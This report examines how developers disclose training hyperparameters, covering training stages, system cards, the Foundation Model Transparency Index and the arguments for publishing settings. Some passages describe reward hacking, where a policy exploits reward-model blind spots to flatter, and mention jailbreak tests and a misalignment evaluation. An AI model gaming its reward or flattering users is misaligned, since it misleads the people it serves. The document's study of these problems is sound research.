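# Disclosure of Training Hyperparameters in Model Cards and Alignment Papers

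## Training objectives, hyperparameters and the documents that report them

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or model parameters. Training adjusts the weights to reduce or increase a quantity called the training objective. In the simplest case, this is the model's error at predicting the next word of a text, which training reduces. The developer chooses the objective and decides how to optimise it, largely by setting hyperparameters. These are values, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training steps, that training does not learn from data.

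A developer can publish a model's training objective and keep the hyperparameters private. People disagree about whether that is acceptable, and much of the disagreement is about the technical question of what hyperparameters do.

### One step of training

Training moves the weights in many small steps. At each step the software draws a batch of examples and computes the loss (an objective to minimise) on that batch. It also computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Then it moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

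$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, t for the number of steps so far, L for the loss and η for the learning rate. L is the objective, and it does not include η. Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 0, and the loss is (θ − 3)², which is smallest at θ = 3. The gradient at 0 is −6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6, while a learning rate of 1 moves it to 6, no closer to 3 than before.

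In practice, this step has several additions, each with its own settings. The usual optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) is AdamW. It replaces the raw gradient with a running average of gradients and rescales that average using a running average of their squares. Two constants, β₁ and β₂, set how fast old gradients fade from these averages. They are unrelated to the β of preference training, discussed below. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Gradient clipping caps the size of any one gradient. A schedule varies the learning rate over the run, typically with a short warm-up and a long decay. Batch size and the number of steps or epochs (passes through the data) determine the amount of training, and a random seed determines the order of the data and other random choices.

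### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model reads a vast body of text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss is the average negative log-probability that it gave to each token $x_t$ in light of the ones before it:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models from the research institute Ai2, gives a full account of its training hyperparameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the learning rate climbs from zero to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over 2,000 steps, then falls along a stretched cosine curve to a tenth of that. Each batch holds about 4.2 million tokens and the run covers 5.93 trillion, or about 1.4 million steps. The 32-billion-parameter model uses twice the batch size and twice the peak learning rate. The higher rate would look odd for a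 larger model if the batch size were not also reported, so readers need both numbers to interpret either. The hyperparameter table is still slightly misleading, because it lists the larger model's final learning rate as 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, which was the target. The developers stopped that run at 5.5 trillion tokens, before its schedule had finished, so the rate actually ended at 6.21 × 10⁻⁵, a figure given in a caption elsewhere.

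Mid-training keeps the pretraining loss but uses a smaller, more selective data mix. In *Olmo 3*, this stage takes 100 billion tokens, and the learning rate falls linearly to zero. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team ran mid-training twice with different data-order seeds and averaged the resulting weights, so the seeds are part of the training recipe. A stage on long documents follows.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer requests by training it on prompts paired with good responses. The loss is again next-token error, normally computed only on the response. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), SFT typically uses a learning rate one to two orders of magnitude below that of pretraining. OLMo 2 used 3 × 10⁻⁴ for pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT. Its successor, Olmo 3, used five to eight times OLMo 2's SFT rate, partly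 because its software packs several examples into each training sequence, which enlarges the effective batch. Readers can't always infer an unreported rate from rules of thumb, however. *Everything in Moderation* (2026), which lists its settings for three stages side by side, reports a higher rate for SFT (5 × 10⁻⁵) than for mid-training (1 × 10⁻⁵).

Reward modelling turns human judgements into a score. People compare two responses to the same prompt x, and a separate model learns to give the chosen one, $y_c$, a higher score r than the rejected one, $y_r$. The standard loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

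$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers mostly train reward models for a single epoch, Lambert notes, to avoid overfitting.

Preference optimisation can also do without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works straight from the pairs. For any response y, let d(y) be the amount by which training has raised its log-probability above the value that a reference model gives it:

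$$d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss then depends on the gap between the two responses:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_c) - d(y_r)\,]\big)$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen reference copy, usually the model after SFT. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference, by more than that of the rejected one. The coefficient β sets the balance between fitting the preferences and staying near the reference. The DPO loss was published in May 2023, but by Lambert's account it was not widely used until people had worked out suitable data and hyperparameters, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. For example, *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) uses a learning rate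 of 10⁻⁶, β = 0.1, batches of 256 and two epochs.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own responses, a reward model or an automatic check (of a mathematical answer, say) scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

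KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β is the KL coefficient. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) pursues this objective with updates of limited size. It multiplies each response's advantage A, meaning how much better the response did than expected, by the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

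so that nothing is gained by pushing ρ further once it has moved more than ε in the desired direction. PPO needs a second network to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and takes as each one's advantage its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

The number of samples per prompt matters a good deal in GRPO, and published values vary. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) uses 32, *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* uses 16, and *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) uses 8. Learning rates vary less. *RL Excursions*, the metacognition paper and *Everything in Moderation*, which uses a close relative of GRPO, all use 10⁻⁶ for RL.

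Developers keep adding stages to training. Several now train specialist models and then merge their skills into one final model through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Lambert reports that Kimi K3 used nine specialists. Xiaomi, which first documented the method for its MiMo-V2 model, did not report how many it used.

The table sets out what a full account would contain.

| Stage | Objective | Hyperparameters to report |
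|---|---|---|
| Every stage | (as below) | Optimizer and its constants; peak learning rate, warm-up and decay; batch size, in examples and tokens; steps or epochs; weight decay; gradient clipping; seed; selection rule |
| Pretraining | Minimise next-token error on broad text | Total tokens; sequence length; weights of any auxiliary losses |
| Mid-training | Minimise the same error on selected data | Starting learning rate; any averaging of runs |
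| Supervised fine-tuning | Minimise next-token error on model responses | Which tokens count towards the loss; packing of examples |
| Reward modelling | Minimise error at predicting which response people prefer | Number of epochs; any margin or extra term in the loss |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | Raise chosen responses over rejected ones, relative to a reference | β; choice of reference model; maximum length |
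| Reinforcement learning (PPO, GRPO) | Maximise reward, usually minus a KL penalty | KL coefficient and where it applies; ε; samples per prompt; sampling temperature; maximum response length; updates per batch |

The selection rule is the easiest entry to forget because it describes discarded runs. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) lists the three learning rates and three values of β tested, along with the pair chosen, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also publishes results from a search over SFT and DPO settings, which the team ran on earlier development versions of OLMo 2. For Olmo 3, the team tried four learning rates at the SFT stage, then spent about twelve hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). It later continued its "best RL run" for another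 21 days to make Olmo 3.1 Think. There must have been other runs, and reporting them would help readers judge how much of the result is luck.

### Inside and outside the objective

Some hyperparameters are terms in the objective and others belong only to the procedure that optimises it. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, writes the two down a few lines apart. The objective is the average of r − λ KL, with λ as the KL coefficient. The update is

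$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta_t)$$

with a plus sign because J is a quantity to maximise. So λ is inside the objective and η outside it.

The hyperparameters inside the objective also include DPO's β, PPO's ε and the weights on auxiliary losses. For example, *Olmo 3* gives a weight of 10⁻⁵ for its "z-loss", a small extra term that keeps the model's raw output scores from growing too large. Learning rate, schedule, batch size, number of steps and seed are outside the objective. A developer who writes "we maximised reward with a KL penalty" may be honest but has disclosed neither group, because the sentence gives no value for the penalty's coefficient and doesn't mention the learning rate or other settings outside the objective.

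Hyperparameters set to zero are also worth reporting. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a KL coefficient of 10⁻³ and an entropy bonus (a reward for varied output) of zero. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* reports a KL coefficient of 0.0. Without that value, readers could not tell whether the KL penalty was unused or just unreported, since many developers of reasoning models have dropped it.

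A few software settings change the training objective but don't look like part of it. Implementations of GRPO, for example, differ in how they average the losses of many tokens into one number. Lambert gives an example with one response of four tokens and another of seven. If the software averages within each response first, each token in the short response gets a weight of 0.25 and each token in the long one gets 0.14. If it averages over all tokens at once, each gets 0.18. Implementations also differ in whether they apply the KL penalty to the reward or directly to the loss. SFT has a similar setting. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in the training data affects a model's alignment, lists "Loss Masking: False" among its SFT settings, which would ordinarily mean that the loss covered the prompts as well as the responses.

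### Where developers report these things

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the model card as a one- to two-page record to accompany a released model. They intended it for readers ranging from software developers to policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions, though *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that such cards suit practitioners and regulators better than affected people. Most of the card covers intended use and measured performance. One prompt asks for information about "training algorithms, parameters", where "parameters" presumably means something like hyperparameters, since a model's weights would not fit on two pages.

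Frontier developers often publish a system card, which is much longer than a model card and mainly about safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on "Model Data and Training", according to its contents list, and more than sixty on evaluations of safety, robustness, alignment and related matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a similar layout, with a section of the same name. Customers, journalists, officials and safety researchers read these documents to learn what a model might do, and few of them intend to build one.

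People who intend to build a model read technical reports, in which a developer describes how it made and tested a model in as much detail as it chooses. Researchers who want to repeat an experiment read the paper's appendix. The appendix of *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* begins with a statement that it provides "the details necessary to replicate our experiments", followed by tables of settings.

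The most exact document is the configuration file, which the training program reads at launch. Lambert's companion code includes one for a small SFT run, and an exercise asks readers to copy it and change only the learning rate. A configuration file contains the unrounded values that the program reads, but it may omit settings that the software fills in by default, and it doesn't include values that the developer tried and rejected. Fully open releases disclose more. *Olmo 3*, an Interconnects newsletter post from inside the project, lists training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs alongside the technical report.

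### Three positions on disclosure

Supporters of publication argue that developers should release hyperparameters with the rest of their methods. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) says that without access to weights, data and methods, "researchers are left studying a black box". Supporters of confidential disclosure want developers to give hyperparameters to regulators and auditors, who could check claims about a model without revealing its training details to competitors. Supporters of withholding argue that developers may keep hyperparameters private because they are the product of expensive experiments. They can point out that Mitchell and colleagues never meant the model card to force developers to reveal proprietary training techniques.

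These camps disagree on three factual questions: how much hyperparameters change what a stated objective produces, whether omitting them stops other teams from replicating a result, and whether outsiders could infer or verify them anyway. If a competent team can guess the missing values, there is little to gain from either withholding or publishing them. If modest changes to the values can alter how a model behaves, the objective alone is weak support for a safety claim.

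## What current model cards and technical reports disclose

Developers of the strongest closed models publish almost nothing about how they configure training, and in some cases don't clearly state the training objective either. Open-weight developers vary a good deal in how much they disclose. Fully open projects such as Olmo 3 publish nearly complete hyperparameters.

### Closed models

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, has a training section of three short paragraphs. In the first, OpenAI writes that it trained the model on diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. In the second, it describes reinforcement learning in general terms, saying that its reasoning models learn to think at length before answering, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The third paragraph doesn't discuss training; it explains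 how to compare evaluation scores with those of older models.

The section does not give the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, number of steps, KL coefficient or number of samples per prompt. It doesn't fully specify the objective either. A reader who knows that reinforcement learning maximises expected reward can infer the general form, but OpenAI doesn't say what was rewarded. "Trying different strategies" is a behaviour the model learned, and many different rewards could have produced it. Most of the description also covers OpenAI's reasoning models as a group, so it would apply equally well to GPT-6 Astra's predecessors.

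OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra's training gives neither the objective nor the hyperparameters in a usable form. It therefore doesn't fit the usual framing of the disclosure question, in which a developer states the objective and withholds the hyperparameters.

How much hyperparameter disclosure matters depends on the claim. In the card's safety overview, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI measured this on the model, so the result doesn't depend on anyone knowing the learning rate. The explanation for the improvement is harder to check. A published learning rate would help only a little,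 because an outsider would need both models' training configurations and probably some extra runs that varied one thing at a time.

OpenAI discloses more about training when readers need the information to interpret a score, as with two disclosures that would be of little use to a competitor. One set of tests uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so they test whether the model's robustness carries over to unfamiliar attacks. Six days after release, OpenAI also revised the card to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training.

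OpenAI describes the training data in a separate document prepared for the EU, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its only figure that bears on the length of training is a ticked box for "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, the highest of three brackets, which has no upper limit. The bracket below it runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3 and a model trained on a thousandth as much text would both fall in it. Dataset size is also an imperfect measure of the length of training, because a developer can train on some of the data several times.

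According to the summary, GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tune of an earlier model, and OpenAI generated some of its training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI also collected some data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before release, and presumably used the newest material in the later stages of training. The form has fields for data sources, crawlers, copyright and illegal content, but none for training settings. Anthropic publishes the same kind of summary, such as its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

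OpenAI has also disclosed that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. This figure indicates the project's scale, but readers can't calculate the total computation without knowing how long training took. The figure also doesn't show how OpenAI divided that computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

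Anthropic's system cards follow a similar pattern. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers training in less than a page, since its contents list shows the sections on training data and process, crowd workers and usage policy all starting on page 10. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, as "a proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of both as undisclosed.

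Later releases don't seem to have changed this. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the November card for those two models and found "no meaningful differences" between its training section and those of earlier cards, though he gave the section a single sentence. The earlier cards presumably include the one for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September.

Some training details would help readers interpret safety tests. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of how well the model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic tested a "helpful-only variant with reduced safety training", presumably so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The variant outperformed Claude Opus 5 but did slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. How closely that result reflects the released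 model's abilities depends on how the variant's training differed from the standard recipe, including any differences in hyperparameters.

### Open-weight and fully open models

A developer can release a model's weights without describing how it trained them. Meta's Llama 4, an older open-weight family, is a convenient example because researchers have checked its documentation item by item. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes a report on each of several companies, scoring each item 0 or 1.

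Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes figures from Meta's model card. Meta pretrained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens using 5.0 million GPU hours, and Llama 4 Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens using 2.38 million GPU hours. But the entries for training stages and training objectives both read "Not disclosed", and CRFM gave Meta no credit for training code.

Meta disclosed that it distilled both models from a larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth, but did not specify the loss in the report. Distillation normally means training a model to match another model's outputs, and developers often combine that with ordinary next-token prediction. If Meta did so, the loss had at least two terms, and their relative weight was an undisclosed hyperparameter.

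Open-weight developers also differ on newer techniques, as with the number of specialist models, which is public for Kimi K3 but not for MiMo-V2.

Fully open projects publish much more. The gaps in the Olmo 3 report mostly concern runs that the team tried and rejected.

The table compares four model families. In the GPT-6 Astra column, "not stated" means the information is missing from both the system card's training section and the EU summary. The Claude column follows DeepLearning.AI's list of undisclosed items. "No entry" in the Llama 4 column is weaker evidence of nondisclosure, because it means only that CRFM's report has no heading for that setting. Meta may have published a value elsewhere.

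| Setting | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Claude Fable 5 (closed) | Llama 4 (open-weight) | Olmo 3 (fully open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training length | "More than 10 trillion tokens" of text data | Not disclosed | About 40 trillion tokens (Scout); 22 trillion (Maverick) | 5.93 trillion tokens (7B); 5.5 trillion (32B) |
| Pretraining optimizer and batch size | Not stated | Not disclosed | No entry | Stated; about 4.2 million tokens per batch (7B) |
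| Pretraining learning rate and schedule | Not stated | Not disclosed | No entry | Peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, cosine decay to a tenth (7B) |
| Post-training stages | Reinforcement learning, in general terms | Not disclosed | "Not disclosed" | Stated |
| Fine-tuning learning rate | Not stated | Not disclosed | No entry | Stated; five to eight times OLMo 2's 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| KL coefficient and samples per prompt | Not stated | Not disclosed | No entry | Stated |
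| Selection rule | Not stated | Not disclosed | No entry | In part; the team tried four fine-tuning learning rates |

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

For Llama 4, Meta gave token counts and GPU hours for pretraining, while for post-training CRFM's report mainly lists the capabilities Meta was aiming for, such as coding and tool use. This is consistent with developers disclosing less about reinforcement learning than about pretraining, which might be expected because reinforcement learning is newer and its recipes change faster.

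In the training section for GPT-6 Astra, the only training method OpenAI describes is reinforcement learning, and its account of pretraining is limited to the data. OpenAI therefore discloses more about reinforcement learning if written descriptions count as disclosure, but the only number it gives is about data, most of which a developer would normally use in pretraining.

Model cards may give less detail about reinforcement learning than about pretraining because pretraining has simple totals. Token counts and GPU hours show customers that a model is big, and regulators can easily put them on a form. Reinforcement learning has no equally familiar total. A KL coefficient of 10⁻³ or a group of 16 samples per prompt means little to anyone who hasn't trained a model this way, so a communications team has no reason to include it. If this is right, the lack of detail is partly a side effect of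 who reads model cards, and secrecy may explain less of it than it appears to. But readership can't fully explain the omissions for closed models, because their pretraining learning rates and batch sizes are missing too, and developers have reported those in technical papers for years.

Olmo 3 is the clearest exception. It reports settings for every stage, but describes the selection rule less completely for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning. Four model families are too few to establish a general trend.

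### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest survey of what developers disclose is an annual index that CRFM runs with researchers at several universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

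The drop from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the index added new indicators and made several others stricter. The index also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. The nine companies that returned from 2024 averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop.

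Some of the decline was real, though. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs, which came third in 2025, reported its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

The December 2025 edition is the current one on the home page, but the models it covers are no longer new. Stanford CRFM (2025) scored OpenAI for o3, Anthropic for Claude 4, Google for Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek for DeepSeek-R1. The scores are therefore better evidence about each company's disclosure habits than about the documents for its latest model.

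Almost none of the index concerns training settings. Of the 34 indicators on how a company builds its model, 20 cover data and nine cover compute. Three, under the heading "Methods", cover whether the company discloses all the stages of development, describes the learning objective or the nature of the update at each stage, and releases code for training and running the model. No indicator covers the learning rate, batch size, KL coefficient or any other hyperparameter, so a company could score 100 without publishing any of them.

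#### What earns the "model objectives" point

Under the scoring rules Stanford CRFM sets out in the Meta report, a company can earn the point for describing an objective by giving the intent of a stage ("making the model less harmful"), naming the loss function, or reporting evaluation results from before and after the stage. Only the loss function is a training objective in the strict sense.

Meta scored 0, with the comment "No information provided", although it submitted its own report and could have filled in the entry. Under the same heading, the index team printed a sample answer it had invented to show what would earn the point. The answer has five sentences and no numbers. It describes the objective of pretraining as "next-token prediction", and says that supervised tuning optimises for "correctness and helpfulness" and that the final stage "reduces disallowed or harmful responses".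 About a paragraph of general description is therefore enough to raise a score on this indicator from 0 to 1, and publishing it would not harm a developer competitively or help anyone repeat the training.

The indicator also covers only the stages that a company chooses to describe. OpenAI's paragraph on reinforcement learning for GPT-6 Astra might well qualify, since it gives the purpose of the one stage it mentions. OpenAI would lose the separate "model stages" point for leaving out the other stages, but not necessarily the point for this indicator.

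#### Where hyperparameters could slip in

Three other indicators relate more closely to hyperparameters. One is the code indicator, since training code usually comes with a configuration file. Under the rules, however, the released code "does not need to match the code used internally", so a company can earn the point with a working example whose settings are unrelated to those of its flagship model.

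The indicator for "deeper model properties" comes closer to covering training hyperparameters, although it is about architecture. To earn the point, a company must describe the architecture in enough detail for someone else to implement it. The sample answer is a link to the configuration file for training the model with a public software library. Such a file would ordinarily include the learning rate and batch size, so a company that followed the sample answer would also disclose hyperparameters that the indicator doesn't require. Meta earned the point with code for the model itself, not a training configuration file.

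The index mentions hyperparameter searches only in an indicator on the total compute used for a model, which includes experiments and "hyperparameter optimization". In Stanford CRFM's invented sample answers, the final run uses 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and the whole project uses 7 × 10²⁶. If a real developer reported those figures, readers would learn that the released model took about 7% of the compute and that the rest went to runs they would never see. That would be a useful clue about the selection rule because it would show how much searching preceded the reported result, though not which settings were rejected.

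A company can score 0 on an item even if it disclosed relevant information. Meta got no credit for energy use because it reported power in watts. But it also reported GPU hours, so readers can calculate the energy: 7.38 million hours at 700 watts is about 5,200 megawatt-hours. Meta lost the point for compute because it gave GPU hours instead of floating-point operations. Strict rules about units make companies easier to compare, but the scores can understate how much usable information a company disclosed.

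#### Openness and incentives

The five open-weight developers in the index averaged about 50, and the eight closed ones about 35. IBM and AI21 Labs account for all of that advantage. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the closed developers' average. Releasing weights is therefore a poor indicator of whether a company documents the rest of its work.

A company's business model is a better guide to how much it discloses. According to Stanford CRFM, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) earned on average around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

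Wan and colleagues offer a related explanation for why the big American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of the ranking. They think these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. That seems right. If the companies respond to the index at all, they respond to the items on it, so adding an indicator for hyperparameters might lead them to publish some. IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list. It is weaker evidence about how much disclosure would hurt a company at the frontier, which has more to lose if competitors copy its methods.

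### Automated scoring of documentation

A team of researchers took a year to produce the 2025 index. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) tried to do something similar using language models, covering 50 models for less than $3.

One study began with a review of documentation for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The cards had 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and information about training appeared under 38. Hyperparameters are hard to look up because they have no standard place in a card. More than 90% of the cards had something on architecture, evaluation metrics and compute requirements, while about 65% covered safety evaluation and about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can explain a model's workings.

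The team built a weighted scoring framework from this material, the EU AI Act and the Stanford index. Safety evaluation accounts for 25% of the score, critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks for 20%, and training data and the model's knowledge cutoff together for 15%. Hardware, software and energy use share 5%, and hyperparameters have no weight.

To score each item in the framework, the software writes search queries and retrieves passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models independently label the information as detailed, mentioned or absent. The software takes the majority label for each item and combines the results using the weights.

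Mamirov and colleagues report scores of about 80% for xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and below 60% for most providers. The largest shortfall was in documentation of deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models together lost 148 of 200 possible points (4 per model). They lost 124 of 200 points on hallucinations and 116 of 200 on child safety.

There are several reasons to treat these numbers as rough. The team doesn't report any comparison with human scorers, so readers can't tell how often the three language models agreed on a wrong label. It also gives no rule for cases where each model assigns a different one of the three labels. The text refers throughout to 23 subsections, but the table of weights lists 36. "Absent" means only that the search found nothing relevant. A web search could easily miss a learning rate in the appendix of a long technical report, so the method would probably do worse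 on hyperparameters than on topics like child safety, which developers put under a clear heading. The team raises a different concern, that companies could write documentation to suit the heavily weighted items and neglect the others, but it thinks the requirement for detailed information makes this harder.

In the same month, xAI scored about 80% in Mamirov and colleagues' review and 14 out of 100 in Stanford's. The two teams did not necessarily score the same model, since Stanford used Grok 3 and Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for Grok 4.1, but the gap probably has more to do with what each team counted. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the weight to risks and safety tests, which take up much of the Grok 4.1 card. Stanford has 34 indicators on data, compute and other inputs, and another 36 on distribution, use and impact. A transparency score can therefore be high or low for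 reasons unrelated to how a company trained its model.

Adding hyperparameters to the automated framework would be cheap, at under six cents per model for the whole assessment. Someone would first have to decide which settings count as a complete answer for each training stage, and then check a sample of the labels by hand.

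## The case for publishing hyperparameters, and the standards that ask for them

Six existing standards partly define which training details a developer should report. The people who wrote them mostly think outsiders should be able to check how a developer made a model, but the standards call for much less detail than that would require.

### Why publish them

The case for publishing hyperparameters comes mainly from builders of fully open models such as Olmo 3, from open-source organisations, and from researchers who want machine learning results to be easier to reproduce. They make three arguments, which don't all support the same amount of disclosure.

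One argument for publishing hyperparameters is the ordinary scientific one that a result nobody can repeat is weak evidence. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) object that most developers release only a model's architecture and final weights. They want developers to release everything they produced along the way, including training configurations, so that others can "independently reproduce results and identify sources of errors, bias or disparities".

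Luck is one source of error in reported scores. Suppose a team tries ten learning rates that work equally well, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of the ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the true average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5 points above. A team that reports only the best score seems to have found an improvement, but a second team that repeats that run will on average see none of it. By this argument, a paper needs to disclose the selection rule as well as the final values.

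It also requires some indication of how much results vary between seeds. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether small models prefer correct solutions when the training data contains one correct and one wrong solution to each problem. Models with 86 million parameters gave 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution and the rest to all the random errors that could have appeared. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would have scored 50%. Across four models trained with different seeds, the standard deviation was 0.8 percentage points. A replicator who got 58% could therefore be fairly confident of having repeated the result, while a score of 51% would show that something was different.

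The argument is weaker for the largest models. Publishing the learning rate doesn't let others reproduce a model if they lack the data or can't afford the run. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, concedes part of this in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes AI training as "challenging to replicate reliably, even by the system's creators". Outsiders might still test the published settings on a smaller model, or restart training from an intermediate checkpoint if the developer released one. The argument applies in full to alignment papers that fine-tune small models.

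Supporters also argue that users and critics can't judge a claimed objective without knowing how hard the developer optimised it. In reinforcement learning, the reward stands in for what people want, and it usually comes from a reward model that makes mistakes. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, start from the well-known problem that a model in training learns to exploit those mistakes, so its scores rise while its answers get further from what people prefer.

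The KL coefficient helps to determine how far this goes. For the objective of expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the reward model overrates a flattering answer by half a point compared with an equally good honest one. If β is 1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^0.5, or about 1.6. If β is 0.1, it multiplies them by e^5, or about 148. Stating the objective without the value of β would not distinguish these two cases. Real runs stop before the optimum, so the learning rate and the number of steps also affect the result.

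Gauthier and colleagues analyse a more complicated case, in which the developer periodically retrains the reward model on the policy's outputs. They show that the full gradient then combines the usual push towards higher reward with a term for how today's outputs will change the reward model at the next retraining. Standard methods omit the second term. The policy then exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting data makes them worse. The team found this in simulations and in a training pipeline for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and reduced the effect by adding a penalty.

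The paper proposes a training method, not a disclosure rule, but it supports the claim that a stated reward leaves much unspecified. A critic with access to the finished model can test directly for a known flaw such as flattery, and the results are better evidence than any value of β. The settings are more useful for deciding what to test for.

An auditor who had signed a confidentiality agreement could use the settings for both of these purposes. The remaining argument, that anyone could check a result without asking for the settings, is the only one that requires publication. The Open Source Initiative defines an open-source AI system partly by the freedom to use it "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission" and the freedom to study how it works. In Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, a co-author of a similar framework explains that openness at each layer, from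 data to documentation, affects "who actually gets to inspect, use, and build on a system". With published settings, a doctoral student who doubts a result can start testing it the same day, and the developer cannot refuse or choose a friendlier examiner.

In a presentation on the Open Source Initiative's definition, the OSPO Alliance (2025) lists a good objection to part of this. Critics say that nobody needs training code to "fork" a model (make their own modified version), since people have already made thousands of derivatives of Llama without it. The Open Source Initiative disagrees, because training code isn't standardised in the way that compilers for ordinary software are. The critics seem to be right about modification, since people fine-tune Llama successfully without knowing what learning rate Meta used. But the existence of derivatives doesn't make it any easier to check a claim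 about how Meta trained the model.

### What the standards ask for

#### Fields for individual values

The original model card proposal has only one prompt that covers hyperparameters ("training algorithms, parameters"), and it appears in a summary list. In the main text, Mitchell and colleagues explain every other prompt about basic model details, from the model's date to its licence, but not this one. They also say that developers may tailor the sections to the model and its audience. A card can therefore follow the proposal without disclosing any hyperparameters.

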